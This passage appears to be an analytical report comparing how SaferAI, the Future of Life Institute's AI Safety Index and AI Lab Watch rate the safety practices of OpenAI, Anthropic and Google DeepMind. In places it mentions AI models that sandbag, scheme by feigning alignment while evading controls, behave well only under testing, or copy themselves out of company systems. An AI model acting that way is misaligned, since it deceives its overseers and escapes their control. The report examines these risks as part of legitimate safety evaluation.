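- **Robustness:** people should not be able to trick the model into giving dangerous help.
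- **Usage monitoring:** OpenAI should be able to detect harmful activity.
- **Trust-based access:** only vetted users should have access to certain capabilities.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each score 50%. Anthropic's target for ASL-3 is that realistic attackers should be highly unlikely to get consistent help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic sets no target for ASL-4. No company gives a measurable target, such as a maximum success rate for attacks.

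SaferAI gives OpenAI 10% for security against theft. OpenAI lists measures it would take to protect a High model but doesn't say what they must achieve, such as which kinds of attacker they must stop. Anthropic gets 50% for aiming to protect ASL-3 models against most attackers, and names the groups it has in mind, including criminal hackers and terrorists. Google DeepMind gets 75% for using security levels from RAND, a US research organisation, which grade protections by how capable an attacker they would stop. Google DeepMind assigns a level to each capability threshold and explains its choices.

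OpenAI's low score seems fair, because it describes its protections without the target they should meet, so a reader can't tell whether they are enough. Google DeepMind's 75% for describing its target needs a qualification, because stronger security is only "recommended" in the passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, and SaferAI normally marks companies down for such weak language. Google DeepMind also leaves out most of the protections it would use, and gets 25% for describing them, half of OpenAI's score.

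SaferAI next asks whether the company has shown that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind gets 50% for its reasoning about security levels, OpenAI gets 25% and Anthropic 10%. OpenAI and Anthropic lose credit for their clauses about competitors. Anthropic writes that if a rival released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also lets the company consider competitors when it judges added risk, but SaferAI marked it down for this under a different criterion, risk tolerance. Google DeepMind's 50% here therefore looks too high beside the other two scores.

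SaferAI gives OpenAI and Anthropic 50% each for their pause commitments and Google DeepMind 10%. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model at the Critical level if it lacks the necessary safeguards, but doesn't say whether it would withdraw a model it had already released. In RSP 2.2, Anthropic mentions withdrawal as a last resort and promises to pause the training of more capable models. The 40-point gap adds 1.3 points to OpenAI's overall lead over Google DeepMind.

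Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in version 3 of the RSP. If SaferAI cut Anthropic's score on this criterion from 50% to 25%, Anthropic's overall score would fall by about 0.8 points, most of its lead over OpenAI.

### Which risks each company covers

OpenAI's 6-point lead over Anthropic on risk identification comes entirely from two criteria. The first is how well a company covers the main risks in the research literature, and the second is whether it explains what it leaves out. Each counts for 5% of the total, the largest weight of the 65 criteria. OpenAI scores 75% on the first and 50% on the second, Anthropic scores 50% and 25%, and Google DeepMind scores 75% and 10%.

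Google DeepMind scores 75% because it covers all four areas SaferAI looks for: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI gets the same score although it does not cover manipulation. Stelling and colleagues credit it for dividing the danger of losing control of a model into four parts, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) and self-replication. They call these parts "tracked subcategories" in their results but "research categories" in their summary of OpenAI. The second term is more accurate, since OpenAI formally tracks only three areas, and these four are not among them. In scoring OpenAI, they therefore treat topics it is studying much like risks for which it has set thresholds.

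OpenAI's 50% for explaining exclusions is harder to justify. OpenAI publishes the tests a risk must pass before the company will track it, such as being plausible, measurable and severe, but does not explain why the risks it leaves out fail those tests. Stelling and colleagues make the same criticism of Meta in the same sentence, but give Meta 10%.

Anthropic scores highest on risk modelling, with 29% to OpenAI's 18% and Google DeepMind's 13%. It promises to make a "compelling case" that it has mapped the most likely and most serious ways its models could cause harm, and it expects outsiders to check its analysis of security threats. None of the three has a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has thought of, and all score 0% on that criterion.

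OpenAI's lead on identification is also recent. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) gives the July scores, when Anthropic had 28% and OpenAI had 27%. OpenAI's score for covering known risks then rose from 50% to 75%, and its score for explaining exclusions rose from 10% to 50%. OpenAI was using the same framework on both dates, so the increases came from a change in how the researchers read it. Together they added 3.25 points overall, more than three times the July gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

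### How much the disputed scores matter

The governance scores also changed between July and December, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had revised its framework. OpenAI gained 25 points for its decision rules and lost 25 each for incident procedures, challenging management and outside audit. Five of Anthropic's governance scores moved by 25 points each, and its governance lead over OpenAI grew from 10 points to 14.

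SaferAI most likely adjusted its scores for consistency when it expanded the comparison from five companies to twelve. The changes mostly cancelled out, and OpenAI's overall score stayed at 33%. The overall scores are therefore more reliable than claims that a company leads on a particular dimension.

The next table shows what would happen to the overall ratings under different but defensible scores for some of the criteria above.

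| Company and criterion | SaferAI's score | Alternative | Effect on company's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: explaining excluded risks | 50% | 10% | −2.0 points |
| OpenAI: evidence for assurance processes | 50% | 10% | −0.6 |
| OpenAI: advisory committee | 90% | 50% | −0.3 |
| OpenAI: frequency of evaluations | 0% | 25% | +0.3 |
| Anthropic: oversight outside the board | 75% | 50% | −0.6 |
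| Anthropic: outside repetition of tests (two criteria) | 50% each | 25% each | −0.6 |
| Anthropic: executive risk officer | 75% | 25% | −0.4 |

OpenAI would lead by about half a point if only Anthropic's scores were changed, but Anthropic would lead by about two points if every change in the table were made. Google DeepMind would remain third either way, since OpenAI would still score about 31% after all four changes to its scores, about 10 points above Google DeepMind.

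## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

Anthropic has come first in all four editions of the AI Safety Index, and OpenAI has been second since July 2025. In the latest edition, from July 2026, OpenAI's safety framework accounts for only a small part of the gap between the two companies. Company governance, harm from products already in use and openness with the public each account for more of that gap.

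### How the panel grades a company

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute grouped 37 indicators into six domains. Each indicator is a specific topic, such as whether independent experts can test a model before its release. The institute's staff gathered what each company had published, along with benchmark results, other groups' research and investigative journalism. They also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing. Five of the nine companies answered, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

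Staff then put the evidence into grading sheets that show side by side what each company does on each indicator. For dangerous capabilities, for example, the sheets list the tests each company ran on one flagship model, how it ran them and what it concluded. In July 2026, these flagship models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect how OpenAI handled Astra later that summer.

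The panel of seven outside experts included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise.

Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade per domain and decides how much each indicator counts, since the institute sets no fixed weights within a domain. One reviewer might base a governance grade mainly on a company's legal structure, while another looks mainly at how it treats whistleblowers. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score, so a company's safety framework determines one sixth of its overall score.

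The grading sheets also define each letter grade. In the risk assessment domain, a B means robust testing with limited outside review, and a C means partial testing with little outside input. These standards are absolute, so all the companies could in principle get an A, or all could fail.

The institute publishes the averages and some of the reviewers' comments but keeps individual grades confidential. Readers can see that a company got a C+, but not whether the reviewers agreed on a C+ or split between a B and a D.

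### The scores in four editions

The institute first published the index in 2024 and now aims for two editions a year, one in summer and one in winter. The table shows each company's letter grade, with the numerical score in brackets for the editions since July 2025.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | C | D+ | D+ |
| July 2025 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C− (1.76) |
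| December 2025 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) |
| July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

In October 2026, the Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition as its newest. The previous winter edition came out in December, so the next one was not yet due.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the same letter grade in 2024. By July 2025 OpenAI was clearly ahead, and the institute headlined its press release *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). Between July and December 2025, OpenAI gained 0.21 points, Google DeepMind gained 0.32, and Anthropic gained 0.03. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic shrank from 0.54 points to 0.36.

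The three companies also moved further ahead of the rest. Google DeepMind's lead over xAI, which came fourth in both 2025 editions, grew from 0.53 points to 0.91. The institute's December press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), highlighted this widening gap.

OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C in July 2026, though its score fell by only 0.03 points, from 2.31 in December to 2.28. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 points, but it kept its C by 0.01 points. The institute appears to round scores down to the nearest letter grade, and a C+ starts at 2.3.

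The institute's July report gives OpenAI a C in its table of results but a C+ in the text directly above, both with a score of 2.28. The C is almost certainly correct. Rounding to the nearest letter would give OpenAI a C+, but it would also give Anthropic a B− for its 2.66, and the institute gives Anthropic a C+ throughout. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported a C for OpenAI.

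A drop of 0.03 points is too small to show that OpenAI's safety practices got worse. If all seven reviewers graded all six domains, a single reviewer who marked OpenAI one step lower in every domain, such as C instead of C+, would reduce its overall score by about 0.04 points. The panel also gained a new member, Trager, between the two editions, and the whole change could come from a newcomer grading slightly more strictly.

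### The grades for safety frameworks

The panel grades frameworks under SaferAI's four headings but makes its own judgements. All three companies had the same grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), but seven months later their grades all differed.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Strengths reviewers named in 2026 | Weaknesses reviewers named in 2026 |
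|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Most detailed definitions and thresholds; an executive responsible for the policy; outside reviews | Retreat from its promise to pause; thresholds mostly without numbers |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | None specific to the framework | Leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group; requirements can loosen if competitors' do; thresholds mostly without numbers |
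| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Security levels based on RAND's | Unclear who makes decisions; no audit; pause commitments effectively void |

The criticism most specific to OpenAI is that its leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to the company is to remove that power. OpenAI's board committee can reverse the leaders' decision, but it would have to step in after the fact, possibly under pressure to release a model on time. With a binding veto, the SAG could stop the release without the board having to intervene.

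Reviewers also wanted thresholds that outsiders could measure. OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers but describes nearly all its capability thresholds in words. According to the grading sheets, OpenAI also doesn't clearly link the thresholds to particular tests. This makes it hard for an outsider to predict which test result would trigger stronger safeguards.

OpenAI does set numerical limits when it tests individual models. According to the grading sheets, GPT-5.5 fell below the limits OpenAI had set beforehand for some of the biological tests most relevant to the Critical threshold. These limits are not part of the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could change them for the next model without revising the framework. Adding them to the framework would address much of the reviewers' complaint.

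The panel gave xAI's framework a D even though it sets numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. One reviewer called the thresholds "effectively non-binding" because xAI names nobody with the authority to act on them.

The third criticism applies to the whole industry. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Reviewers objected that OpenAI's framework lets the company change its requirements in response to competitors' actions. They saw a risk that each company would use the others' lower standards to justify lowering its own. Russell said companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so."

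The changes in the grades don't closely match this criticism. Anthropic's grade rose even though it dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, between the two editions, and one reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers may have thought Anthropic's new outside reviews and more detailed risk reports outweighed the lost commitment. They may also have disagreed, with higher grades from some offsetting lower grades from others. The individual grades are confidential, so it's impossible to tell.

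Anthropic's rise and Google DeepMind's fall could also be small. A change from 2.69 to 2.70 turns a C+ into a B−, and a change from 2.30 to 2.29 turns a C+ into a C. OpenAI's unchanged C+ is easier to interpret because reviewers assessed the same framework document for both editions. The competitor clause they criticised in July was already there in December.

### Where Anthropic's lead comes from

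The institute publishes only letter grades for each domain. The table converts the July 2026 grades to their numerical values to show roughly where the companies differ.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic's lead over OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | 1.0 |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | 0.7 |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | 0.6 |
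| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | 0.4 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | 0 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | 0 |
| Total | | | | 2.7 |

Governance accounts for about 37% of Anthropic's lead and frameworks for about 15%. These shares are estimated from letter grades, and scores with the same letter can differ by up to 0.4 points. The letter grades put Anthropic ahead by a total of 2.7 points across six domains, an average of 0.45, but its actual overall lead is 0.38. The governance gap could be from about 0.7 to 1.3 points, and the frameworks gap from almost nothing to about 0.7. Governance is probably the largest source of Anthropic's lead, though current harms could be close.

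OpenAI could not match Anthropic's overall score by improving its safety framework alone. It would need to gain about 2.3 points in that domain, where its C+ is already worth at least 2.3, so even an A+, worth 4.3, would leave it slightly behind. A better framework could easily restore OpenAI's overall C+, however, since that would take only about 0.12 more points in the domain.

The letter grades understate OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind. Converted to points, they differ by 0.3 in each of three domains (frameworks, existential safety and governance), or 0.15 overall. The published overall scores are 0.27 points apart, so nearly half of OpenAI's lead comes from differences too small to change a letter grade.

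The current harms domain covers how models perform on safety benchmarks and what harm companies' products have reportedly done. OpenAI and Anthropic had the best benchmark results, but reviewers marked OpenAI down for its record in real-world use. They cited Adam Raine, whose family is suing OpenAI over his suicide and alleges that the company removed safeguards over time. Reviewers also criticized Anthropic for what they called "questionable military engagements", but credited it for refusing to allow certain uses, such as domestic surveillance. Most of these issues have little to do with the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover.

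On information sharing, Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a specification of how the models should behave. OpenAI published only a specification. Reviewers described Anthropic's engagement with lawmakers as generally positive and OpenAI's as more hostile. They mentioned that OpenAI opposed California's SB 53, changed its position on Illinois legislation within a month, and was connected to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group.

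The existential safety domain covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers found that none of the three had an explicit strategy, but they scored higher than the other six companies because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Several reviewers said that both OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build AI that can improve itself, at the risk of permanently losing control of it. All three companies had a D in December, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since risen to a D+.

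### Governance and whistleblowing

The index's governance domain is mostly about whistleblowing. Three of the four indicators cover how much of its whistleblowing policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. The fourth covers whether the company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit.

Of the nine companies, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a published whistleblowing policy in July 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

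Reviewers credited the policies they saw with offering several ways to report a concern, including anonymous ones. The policies also covered problems specific to AI companies, such as breaches of a safety framework or misleading statements to regulators, and included some protection from retaliation. They were much weaker on what happens after a report. Even the best companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigations and on checking that the system works. So an OpenAI employee can find out how to report a breach of the Preparedness Framework, but has little assurance about how the company would investigate it.

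Since OpenAI and Anthropic both publish a policy, their track records and legal structures probably explain most of the gap between them. Reviewers found that OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers was inconsistent with its policy, and cited the alleged firing of an employee, Ryan Beiermeister. They made the same criticism of Google DeepMind, citing complaints of retaliation and staff protests over military contracts. The institute does not name Anthropic as having this problem. It says less about legal structure, so it's unclear how much credit reviewers gave Anthropic for its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

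Track records are important evidence, because a policy is of little use if staff are afraid to rely on it. But track records are hard to compare, because reviewers learn only about disputes that become public, and an allegation may be wrong. A company with no reported cases might treat its staff well, or its staff might be too afraid to speak. The panel disagreed about how to grade the smaller companies, which had no reported cases and few published policies.

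OpenAI's governance grade fell from C+ in December 2025 to C in July 2026, while Anthropic's rose from B− to B. In grade points, the gap grew from 0.4 to 1.0. OpenAI still had a published policy in July 2026, so its lower grade more likely reflects reviewers' views of its conduct or structure than of its openness about the policy.

The index gives OpenAI more credit for its whistleblowing policy than SaferAI does, because the index's reviewers could consider the policy itself and not only the Preparedness Framework's description of it. Anthropic ranks ahead under both approaches.

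### Risk assessment and outside testing

OpenAI led the risk assessment domain in July 2026, although all three companies got a C+. Its lead over Anthropic must therefore be less than 0.4 points. The Future of Life Institute attributes OpenAI's lead to the breadth of its own tests and the range of outsiders who tested its model.

The evidence on breadth of testing is mixed. The grading sheets divide dangerous capabilities into five areas, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested for all of them. OpenAI reported no tests for manipulation, which its framework doesn't track, but it ran more tests than the others in some areas. For biological and chemical risks, the sheets list nine kinds of evaluation for GPT-5.5, including work by outsiders, and five each for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two reviewers thought OpenAI had the broadest coverage, while another praised Anthropic's tests for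 scheming and for the ability to carry out AI research.

OpenAI has a stronger claim on outside testing. The table shows who tested each company's flagship model before release, according to the grading sheets.

| Company and model | Outside testers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, and government institutes in the US and UK | Deception, biology, cybersecurity |
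| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK government institute | Cybersecurity, misalignment |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, loss of control, manipulation |

OpenAI also gave its testers fairly deep access. At least one had continuous access to the model for two to three weeks. Some could use versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and those who needed to could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This access matters because a tester who sees only the finished product can't easily tell what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. OpenAI also showed the UK institute its prototype safeguards and unpublished information about how it monitors for misuse.

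These testers were not fully independent. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, although some decline, and it says payment never depends on the results. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish what they find before release, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system card. Testers can later test the public version and publish without permission. A serious problem might therefore stay private until after the model is released.

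None of the nine companies had outside experts check the quality of its safety evaluations. An outside test can reveal a danger that the company missed, but it doesn't show whether the company's own tests were well designed or accurately reported. Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on frameworks, which is not quite the same as checking the quality of their evaluations.

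The timing of OpenAI's outside tests was another weakness. OpenAI told the institute that the tests finished only after staff had been using the model widely. If the model had been able to sabotage research or copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, the tests might have come too late. The institute recommends that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use.

OpenAI may have lost credit here for disclosing when its outside tests finished relative to internal use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify this timing, so they may have had the same problem. The institute writes that OpenAI was the only company to disclose it, but the institute's own grading sheet records that Meta finished its tests before broad internal use, which shows that the safer order is possible.

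OpenAI's grade for risk assessment fell from B in December 2025 to C+ in July 2026, and Anthropic's fell by the same amount. One possible reason is that no company reported an uplift trial for its latest flagship model. These trials measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help. Anthropic had run two on the previous version of its model, while OpenAI had not mentioned any since it released GPT-5. Another possible reason is that the 2026 survey asked for more detail about testers' financial and other ties to the companies, which gave reviewers more reason to question the testers' independence. Either could have lowered the grades even if OpenAI's testing had not gotten worse.

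### Objections to the index

The institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on public information and cannot verify what companies tell it. Companies rarely disclose how they protect their model weights, for example, so the index has no indicator of how well they do so in practice. The panel can judge OpenAI's written security plans, but not whether OpenAI has carried them out.

A more basic objection is that the grades depend on the panel's discretion, so they can change when the panel does. Two reviewers with the same evidence can give different grades because they care about different indicators. The institute accepts that expert judgement is in tension with consistent grading, and tries to limit the problem by giving all reviewers the same definition of each letter grade.

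Fixed weights would also require judgement, and SaferAI's choice of weights can decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic comes first. The index's grades don't depend entirely on one team's priorities. Their disadvantage is that readers can't recalculate them with different weights, as they can with SaferAI's ratings. The institute could reduce this problem by publishing the individual grades without names.

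Changes to the indicators also make it harder to compare editions. The edition that Stelling and colleagues described had 33 indicators, the December 2025 edition had 35 and the July 2026 edition had 37. The institute says it has kept the indicators largely stable. The July edition carried over all 35 from December and added two to the current harms domain, on major safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's grade in that domain rose from C− to C, but the panel was considering a wider range of evidence, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's products became safer. The other five domains are easier to compare, although the companies' flagship models change between editions.

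Another concern is that the Future of Life Institute says it advocates for policy in the United States and the European Union, and some of the indicators reward companies for taking its side. One covers a company's position on AI safety laws. Another covers whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A third gives credit for answering the institute's survey. A company could manage its risks well and still disagree with the institute about a particular law.

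The institute's main answer is that independent experts decide the grades. It chose them partly because they had no conflicts of interest. This stops staff from adjusting a result they dislike, but staff still choose the indicators, the evidence and the experts. Some of the experts are campaigners themselves. David Krueger, a panel member who founded Evitable, called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous".

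A panel that is generally critical of AI companies would probably lower all their grades without changing the order much. The three indicators above could affect the order, because OpenAI lost credit for its lobbying. But the information sharing domain has ten indicators, and if reviewers weighted them equally, these three would make up a twentieth of the overall score. Without that domain, Anthropic would still lead OpenAI by 2.1 points in letter values across the other five, and OpenAI would lead Google DeepMind by 0.9.

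## AI Lab Watch's scorecard

In July 2025, the scorecard on Zach Stein-Perlman's website, AI Lab Watch, gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%. Stelling and colleagues, who scored only framework texts, instead ranked Google DeepMind below both OpenAI and Meta.

Stein-Perlman launched the site on 30 April 2024, rebuilt it in May 2025 and stopped maintaining it that September. He wrote in a notice on the site that he might return or hand it to someone else, but gave no reason for stopping. The scorecard is now out of date because it predates Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's current frameworks, and because its evidence about OpenAI's testing comes from models that OpenAI has since replaced.

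### How one person scored the companies

Stein-Perlman used public information to score each company on the actions he thought it should take. He grouped these criteria into categories and weighted them by how much they currently mattered for safety and how much they could reveal about a company.

The second consideration probably explains why he gave security and preventing misuse 12% each, even though he wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) that security was much harder and more important. Outsiders can try to trick a public model into giving dangerous help, but they can't inspect how a company guards its model weights.

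The 2024 scorecard had categories for deployment, training, risk assessment, security, internal governance and alignment research, among others. By one reader's count, half of the governance points were for having whistleblower policies and not using non-disparagement agreements.

In *I made a new safety scorecard* (2025), Stein-Perlman said he had redone the content from scratch. The new version had seven categories, none of them for internal governance. The second-largest weight went to preventing scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working to get around their controls.

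OpenAI and Anthropic led the 2024 scorecard, but OpenAI lost its place to Google DeepMind after the rewrite. Because the rewrite introduced new criteria and weights, the change is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's practices got worse.

The table gives the scores and weights of 13 July 2025.

| Category | What Stein-Perlman looked for | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
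| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | Ways to catch scheming models and use them safely | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | Published research and help for outside researchers | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | Safeguards for models that customers use remotely | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | Protection from the most capable state hackers | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
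| Sharing risk information | Disclosure of incidents, risks and capabilities | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | Plans in case dangerous capabilities come soon and safety is hard | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Overall | | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Stein-Perlman made small changes to the scores before he stopped updating them. OpenAI rose from 5% to 9% on misuse and from 32% to 34% on risk assessment, while Google DeepMind fell from 56% to 52% on safety research. If the weights and the scores for information sharing and planning stayed as they were in July, the final totals were about 28% for Anthropic, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for OpenAI.

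Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI in every category, so no choice of weights would have put OpenAI first. Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI was much less secure.

### Why Google DeepMind finished ahead of OpenAI

Safety research accounts for 2.7 points of Google DeepMind's 3.6-point lead in July. Without that category, OpenAI would have been slightly ahead on the estimated final scores. Publishing research and giving outsiders access to models can make the whole industry safer, but they are not safeguards on a company's own models.

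Google DeepMind gained another 1.6 points on planning and 1.3 on scheming. In his August 2025 comparison of the companies' safeguards, Stein-Perlman wrote that Google DeepMind had a good abstract plan for misaligned models, but he didn't find it credible without more detail. He thought OpenAI's plan mixed reasonable and confused ways of showing that a model was safe, and he expected the company to rely on the confused ones. OpenAI's 0% for planning still looks harsh, since he considered some of its options reasonable.

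On security, Google DeepMind had plans up to the fourth of RAND's five levels, while OpenAI had said only that it would write a stricter standard later. This was worth 0.6 points. Stein-Perlman thought that AI capable of greatly speeding up AI research would need the fifth level, which no company was on track to reach in time, so even the best score was 5%.

OpenAI recovered 1.5 points by sharing more information about risks and 0.8 on risk assessment. It also had a slight lead on misuse, which grew after it released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. This was the first model that OpenAI called safe because of its safeguards, and not only because it lacked dangerous abilities. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* (2025), another of Stein-Perlman's posts, gives OpenAI's own figures. Safety training prevented bad answers to 88% of the prompts in one test set and 97% in another, and a separate monitor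 scored 84% on a third. He judged these defences moderately robust but doubted that they would stop skilled, persistent users. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about how its safeguards worked.

### What the framework contributed

Stein-Perlman's scorecard had no category for safety frameworks. About 16.4 of OpenAI's 17.4 points in July came from risk assessment, safety research and information sharing, which depend mainly on the tests a company runs and what it publishes. The other four categories, on safeguards and planning, are closer to what the Preparedness Framework covers. They made up 51% of the weight, but OpenAI earned only one point in them.

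His opinion of the document was low. On his blog, Stein-Perlman called the April 2025 version an improvement but "underspecified and totally inadequate", above all on misalignment. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he made several specific complaints:

- A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it can help "novice" actors create known threats. OpenAI doesn't say whether that means nearly all novices or one in ten thousand.
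- The High threshold for cybersecurity refers to "automating" attacks, but a model could make human hackers far more dangerous before it automated their work.
- Only cyber capabilities clearly trigger safeguards against misalignment.
- OpenAI could treat good behaviour in tests as evidence that a model is aligned. A scheming model might behave well throughout testing and cause harm only rarely after release.

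The last complaint is the most serious, because OpenAI says any one of several kinds of evidence could be enough to address a risk. If one kind is unsound, OpenAI could follow its framework exactly and still approve a dangerous model.

Stein-Perlman was kinder about the competitor clause, which reviewers for the Future of Life Institute later criticised. OpenAI promises that if it relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival, it will keep them stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. He didn't trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger, but thought the clause might make the company more willing to admit that they were inadequate.

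He called the other frameworks "quite inadequate too", and Stein-Perlman had described Google DeepMind's first version as "weak and unambitious" in the title of a May 2024 post. His ranking therefore doesn't show that he preferred Google DeepMind's framework to OpenAI's.

### AISafetyClaims.org

In May 2025 Stein-Perlman started a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, at AISafetyClaims.org. He introduced it in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025) as a study of how companies test for dangerous capabilities and what they conclude from the results. He summarised its main finding in the title of a post that June, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published test results, but usually didn't explain why those results meant a model was safe.

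OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. It wrote that one was close to saturation, meaning that the model scored too well for the test to be useful. On the other three, its models matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, and it didn't say what result would have changed that conclusion.

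For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests on chemistry and biology with no human scores for comparison. It based its conclusion on open-ended testing but gave no details. Anthropic set thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain them, and Stein-Perlman called two of them absurd.

The companies' reasoning about cyberattacks had similar gaps. OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system. OpenAI said its models did not do well enough on these challenges to be dangerous, but did not say what score would be. Anthropic said only that Claude Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on three simulated networks, although the predecessor had already passed two of them. Google DeepMind's reported results were low enough to suggest that its model was safe, but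 the company had not said what score would be dangerous either.

The companies' elicitation also often seemed weak. Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for one model on a set of AI research tasks and 0.24 for the next, but METR had already got 0.51 from the older model. Anthropic said the figures weren't directly comparable, but didn't explain how much of the difference came from weaker testing. Google DeepMind's score on another research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at such tasks.

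These cases are good evidence that a company can publish many results and still leave outsiders unable to check its conclusion, but they are of little use for ranking the companies because Stein-Perlman chose them as examples of bad practice. After reading OpenAI's report on ChatGPT Agent, he judged OpenAI's work on tests and safeguards similar in quality to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, though he thought Anthropic was better in other ways.

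By August 2025 all three companies accepted that their best models might help people make biological weapons, so their safety claims depended on safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic had published the best evidence about blocking misuse, followed by OpenAI. He wanted the companies to meet the third of RAND's security levels for protecting model weights from theft. Google DeepMind claimed the second level, which he found believable but too low, and he guessed that OpenAI was slightly above that level. Anthropic claimed protection against organised criminals. Like Campos, Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic's standard no longer covered many insiders, whose accounts hackers can often take over.

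### Objections to the scorecard

At the launch in 2024, one reader complained that Stein-Perlman had concentrated on AI systems escaping human control and neglected dangers such as biological weapons. He kept that emphasis in 2025, giving scheming nearly twice the weight of misuse. He thought misuse was easier to prevent, and that everyone would notice the problem before it threatened humanity's survival. Swapping the two weights would not have changed the order of the companies, and Google DeepMind would still have led OpenAI by about three points in July.

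Others thought Stein-Perlman had underrated Google's security, since the company had protected valuable systems for much longer than OpenAI or Anthropic. He agreed, but said he couldn't find objective criteria for measuring this from public information. Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI might have been larger if he could have seen how well each company protected its models.

A third objection was that he gave no points for how companies behaved towards proposed AI laws. He soon added a page on the subject, but the 2025 scorecard still had no category for it. OpenAI's lobbying, for which it lost credit in the AI Safety Index, therefore does not explain its third place here.

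The percentages drew criticism when Stein-Perlman relaunched the site. In the discussion under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), one reader called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 37% or 50% was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman admitted that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" but thought they were much better than nothing. One of the site's designers added that they helped readers find the categories where companies differed most. That use is reasonable as long as readers remember that each percentage is a share of the points on one person's list.

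Because the scores relied on public information, they also depended partly on who replied to Stein-Perlman. In *Questions for labs*, he reported that an Anthropic employee had sent corrections, including two pieces of previously non-public information, and that he had updated the site in response. No other company had sent substantive corrections by then. Replying may have helped Anthropic's score in 2024, but a few clarified policies can't explain its 10-point lead over OpenAI in 2025.

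## Rankings from narrower studies of commitments and transparency

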